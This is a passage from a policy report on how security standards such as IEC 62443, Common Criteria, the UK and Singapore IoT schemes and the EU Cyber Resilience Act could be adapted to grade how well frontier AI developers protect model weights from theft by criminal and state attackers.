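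The developer in the test case could put its weight storage in a separate zone with a target level of 4 and buy storage with a capability level of 4. If it then gave all 200 employees permission to read the files, the achieved level would be much lower. People often fail to distinguish between these levels when they discuss AI security. The RAND level in Google DeepMind's recommendations, for example, is a target, whereas the security reviews reported in December 2026 seem to have assessed what OpenAI and Anthropic had achieved.

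Zones would suit a frontier developer well, because the developer could set much stricter requirements for the servers that hold weights than for its marketing department. The requirements also fall into seven groups, including data confidentiality, restricted data flow and availability, and each group has its own four levels. A developer could aim for level 4 on confidentiality and accept level 2 on availability, since an outage would harm it much less than a theft.

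However, the descriptions of the levels give no figures. RAND's OC3, OC4 and OC5 attackers could all fit level 4, although the largest of their budgets is a thousand times the smallest, so a company could claim level 4 after planning only for a crime syndicate. Each level also requires a system to have certain functions, but having all of them does not prove that the system would stop the attacker.

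Certification has mostly not covered operating plants. As of June 2025, the ISASecure programmes certified products, systems and suppliers' development processes. A programme for assessing a whole site was still under development, as was the part of the series on rating an operating plant's security. A frontier developer would need a whole-site assessment, because a thief can exploit its staff and procedures as well as its equipment.

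### Common Criteria and the scoring of attacks

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. At the higher grades, the evaluator analyses the design for weaknesses and then tries to break in, playing an attacker of a specified strength. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' manual, has a table for scoring how much an attack demands of the attacker. It covers five factors:

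- Time: from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months.
- Expertise: from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields.
- Knowledge of the product: from 0 for public information to 11 for secrets that only a few people know.
- Window of opportunity: from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access lasting a month or more.
- Equipment: from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment.

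The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works. A total of 10 to 13 means the attack needs "Enhanced-Basic" potential, 14 to 19 means "Moderate", 20 to 24 means "High" and 25 or more means "Beyond High". A product can earn the top grade only if no attack scoring below 25 works. Even the lowest grade requires that no attack scoring below 10 works.

The manual illustrates this with a terminal that locks after repeated wrong guesses. A four-digit code without repeated digits or simple sequences has 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and will need about 2,513 on average, which takes 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment can do this, so the attack scores only 1 and the terminal fails every grade.

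The same table can be used to score the recruited employee's theft. The ratings below are only an illustration, because Common Criteria evaluates products rather than companies. They assume that the employee already knows how to reach the file and needs no time to prepare.

| Factor | No limit on outgoing data | Limit of 1 megabit per second | Same limit, file compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
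| Time | 2.2 hours: 0 | 93 days: 13 | 23 days: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Known only within certain teams: 7 | Known only within certain teams: 7 | Known only within certain teams: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Less than a day: 1 | More than a month: 10 | Less than a month: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 33 | 18 |
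| Potential needed | Enhanced-Basic | Beyond High | Moderate |

The bandwidth limit triples the score, which is much more useful to know than that the developer has "appropriate" protection. But an evaluator who overlooked compression would give the developer the top grade, even though the system can withstand only an Enhanced-Basic attacker.

The scale also doesn't extend far enough to cover state attackers. An attack that takes more than six months and needs experts in several fields scores at least 27, which is above "High", even if every other factor is zero. A product could therefore earn the top grade and still be vulnerable to such an attack. RAND's OC4 and OC5 operations have the time and staff for one, so grading protection against either would require new bands above "High".

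Adding them would fit how people already use the method. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators are expected to adjust them for different technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes separate guidance for two kinds of hardware in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) and *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

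A comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, shows that the smartcard table separates the effort of discovering an attack from the effort of repeating it on another card. This distinction makes sense for cards that thousands of people carry, but it matters much less for weights, because the first successful theft is irreversible.

Combined attacks are harder to score. The manual warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, can together make a product easier to attack. Yet the GlobalPlatform group notes that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". A state could easily combine a bribed employee, an undisclosed software flaw and a compromised supplier.

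### Consumer devices: from a British code to a law

The closest precedent for the UK's AI code is the voluntary code the government published in 2018 for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and smart speakers. ETSI turned that code into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, much as it later turned the AI code into EN 304 223.

The government then made part of the code compulsory. According to its guidance page, *Regulations*, the legal duties come from the code's top three principles. These duties took effect on 29 April 2024 under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023). Each product must have a unique password or let the user choose one. The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long it will provide security updates.

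These duties are easy to check. An inspector can test for a shared default password in minutes, and the other two only require the manufacturer to publish information. The law doesn't set a minimum period for updates. If Parliament took the same approach to the AI code, it might well choose duties such as keeping an inventory or publishing a contact for security reports. The duty to give weights "proportionate" protection would be much harder to enforce.

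The law also took about six years to follow the first code. At that pace, the AI code of January 2025 would lead to its first legal duties around 2031, although ETSI has moved faster this time, completing the European standard in under a year.

Singapore added testing with a four-level label, which its Cyber Security Agency introduced in October 2020. The agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) describes the label.

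| Level | What the product must meet | How someone checks it | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three basic provisions of EN 303 645 | The manufacturer declares conformity and a laboratory reviews the evidence | None specified |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of EN 303 645 | As for level 1 | None specified |
| 3 | Also secure development practices | A laboratory also scans the software for known flaws and malware | "Script kiddies" using ready-made tools |
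| 4 | Also resistance to common attacks | A laboratory also tries to break in | "A basic attacker" |

Like the STAR levels for the AI Controls Matrix, the levels mainly grade how thoroughly someone has checked the product. Both attackers in the specification are weak. The level 4 test should take no more than 15 working days, including the report, and testers are not normally expected to attempt advanced attacks such as using lasers on a chip. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* describes the four levels as reflecting rising resistance to "basic attacks".

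The label has nevertheless become influential. Singapore requires it for some kinds of device, and Finland, Germany, South Korea and the UK have recognition agreements with the scheme. But British law accepts a Singapore label of any level as proof of compliance with the three duties, so a manufacturer that paid for a break-in test gets no more credit under that law than one that only declared its conformity.

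The British code gained legal force, laboratory testing and international recognition, but it was never meant to protect against strong attackers, and nobody extended it to do so. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020) says it is meant to protect against "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses" and does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated ones. ETSI expected later editions to make some recommendations mandatory, which would raise the minimum for everyone without creating grades of security.

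EN 304 223 could easily develop the same way. A government might make a few of its provisions compulsory, and laboratories might test against them, without anyone defining "proportionate".

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is now giving legal force to a much larger set of standards. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in December 2027, sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The first supporting standard came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the European Commission requested the set, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 standards are in preparation.

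The first standard contains general principles for managing security throughout a product's life. Later ones will add detailed requirements for particular products. ETSI released final drafts of 17 of these in August 2026, for products such as operating systems, firewalls, browsers and connected toys (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The drafts set minimum security features, and ETSI expected to finish them by December.

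A general standard does not have to cover every case, because a specialised standard can build on it. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for password managers*, for instance, pairs technical requirements with criteria for assessing them. A similar document for frontier developers could build on EN 304 223 and specify exactly what an assessor should check about the security of model weights.

However, the Act applies to products on the EU market and the cloud functions that support them. A cluster that trains an unreleased model is neither, so a weight-security standard would need to get its legal force from another law, such as the AI Act. Legal force also would not make the standard grade security by attacker, since a law can impose the same minimum on every product in a category.

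### Would the conditions for grading hold for a frontier developer?

Attacker-based grading works best when the thing being tested has clear boundaries. A laboratory can test a smartcard design by buying ten cards and destroying nine. The developer in the test case has two data centres, 200 people with access, outside suppliers and software that changes every week. Some ways of getting the weights, such as bribery, also target people rather than equipment.

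Zones partly solve this. An assessor could grade only the systems that hold weights, along with the people and connections that can reach them, as the SL5 draft does with its enclaves. The smaller the zone, the more it resembles a product. But the developer would have to rearrange its work first, because if hundreds of researchers use a cluster freely, a boundary around it would include most of the company.

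Graders also need to know how attackers work. For the top three Common Criteria grades, evaluators must search conference papers and university theses for possible attacks. This is a reasonable way to find methods that criminals might use, but it won't reveal everything available to an OC5 operation, whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. A grade against OC5 would therefore be partly a guess. A grade against OC4 would involve less guessing, because security teams already know many of the routes an OC4 operation would use.

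A laboratory can test parts of an attack. An OC4 operation of 100 people for a year takes about 23,000 working days, which a laboratory could not match for every assessment, and testers can't bribe or threaten real employees. But Common Criteria lets evaluators estimate the rest of an attack once they have shown that it would work. For example, a developer could give testers an ordinary employee's account and ask them to get one gigabyte of weights past its controls. That takes about two hours at one megabit per second, and the testers can calculate the time for the other 999 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model. They would still have to judge whether the developer would have noticed before the transfer finished.

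Finally, somebody has to choose the level. In IEC 62443, the plant's owner does, and it has good reason to be careful because an explosion would destroy its own plant. Suppliers must then meet that level to win the contract. In Common Criteria, a group of buyers can write the requirements for a type of product, including the grade it must meet.

A frontier developer has no such customer for its internal security. It owns the weights, builds the protection and, even under the EU's Code of Practice, largely chooses its own target. Yet it would bear only part of the harm from a theft. This condition is the furthest from being met but the simplest to fix. A regulator could require SL3 for one class of model and SL4 for another without waiting for new technology. A government could do the same in its contracts for AI services.

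### Objections to a graded standard for weights

Few companies would need such a standard, perhaps only the 5 to 15 that the EU Code's security chapter was meant for. ETSI, by contrast, sent its Cyber Resilience Act drafts to 41 member organisations across Europe. With so few developers, the companies being assessed might largely write their own requirements, and a single company that objected to an expensive measure could weaken it for everyone.

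Chipmakers, cloud companies, testing laboratories and security agencies have relevant knowledge besides that of developers, and all would have a part in protecting weights. Several of these groups contributed to the SL5 draft. Not every detail needs broad agreement. As in Common Criteria, the general method can stay in the main standard while a smaller group of specialists maintains the scoring guidance for one technology. A regulator should still choose the level, because specialists employed by developers would have a conflict of interest.

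Slow revision is a more serious problem. ISAGCA reports that IEC 62443 has a five-year update cycle, yet the 2013 edition of the part with the security levels was still current in June 2025. British law still refers to the 2020 edition of EN 303 645, although ETSI (2024) has released a newer one. Frontier AI changes far more in five years than a chemical plant does, and the attackers may too. The Common Criteria manual notes that freely available tools can let people with little expertise carry out difficult attacks. The British government's pilot projects in finding vulnerabilities suggest that AI could do this for many attacks at once.

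A standard can reduce the delay by keeping its stable and changing parts in separate documents. A definition of an attacker, such as "an operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million", could remain useful for a long time, while every few months specialists revised the list of attacks and the points for each. Common Criteria (2025) already issues corrections and interpretations between editions. Singapore requires laboratories to spend at least four days of a level 4 test on attacks they choose themselves, and uses what they learn to update the compulsory tests. Hardware and buildings would still be slow to change.

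The last objection concerns secrecy. Governments know the most about how states break into companies and won't publish what they know, so a public standard might overlook the methods that matter most. It might also help attackers by listing every defence.

Grading by resources avoids some of this difficulty. A standard can specify the attacker's staff, time and budget, as RAND did, without revealing any techniques. Detailed test methods could go only to approved laboratories, with help from security agencies. But outsiders would then have to trust a grade without seeing the evidence for it. And if the agencies withheld their best information, a laboratory could honestly certify a developer at SL4 while a state still had a way in unknown to the testers.
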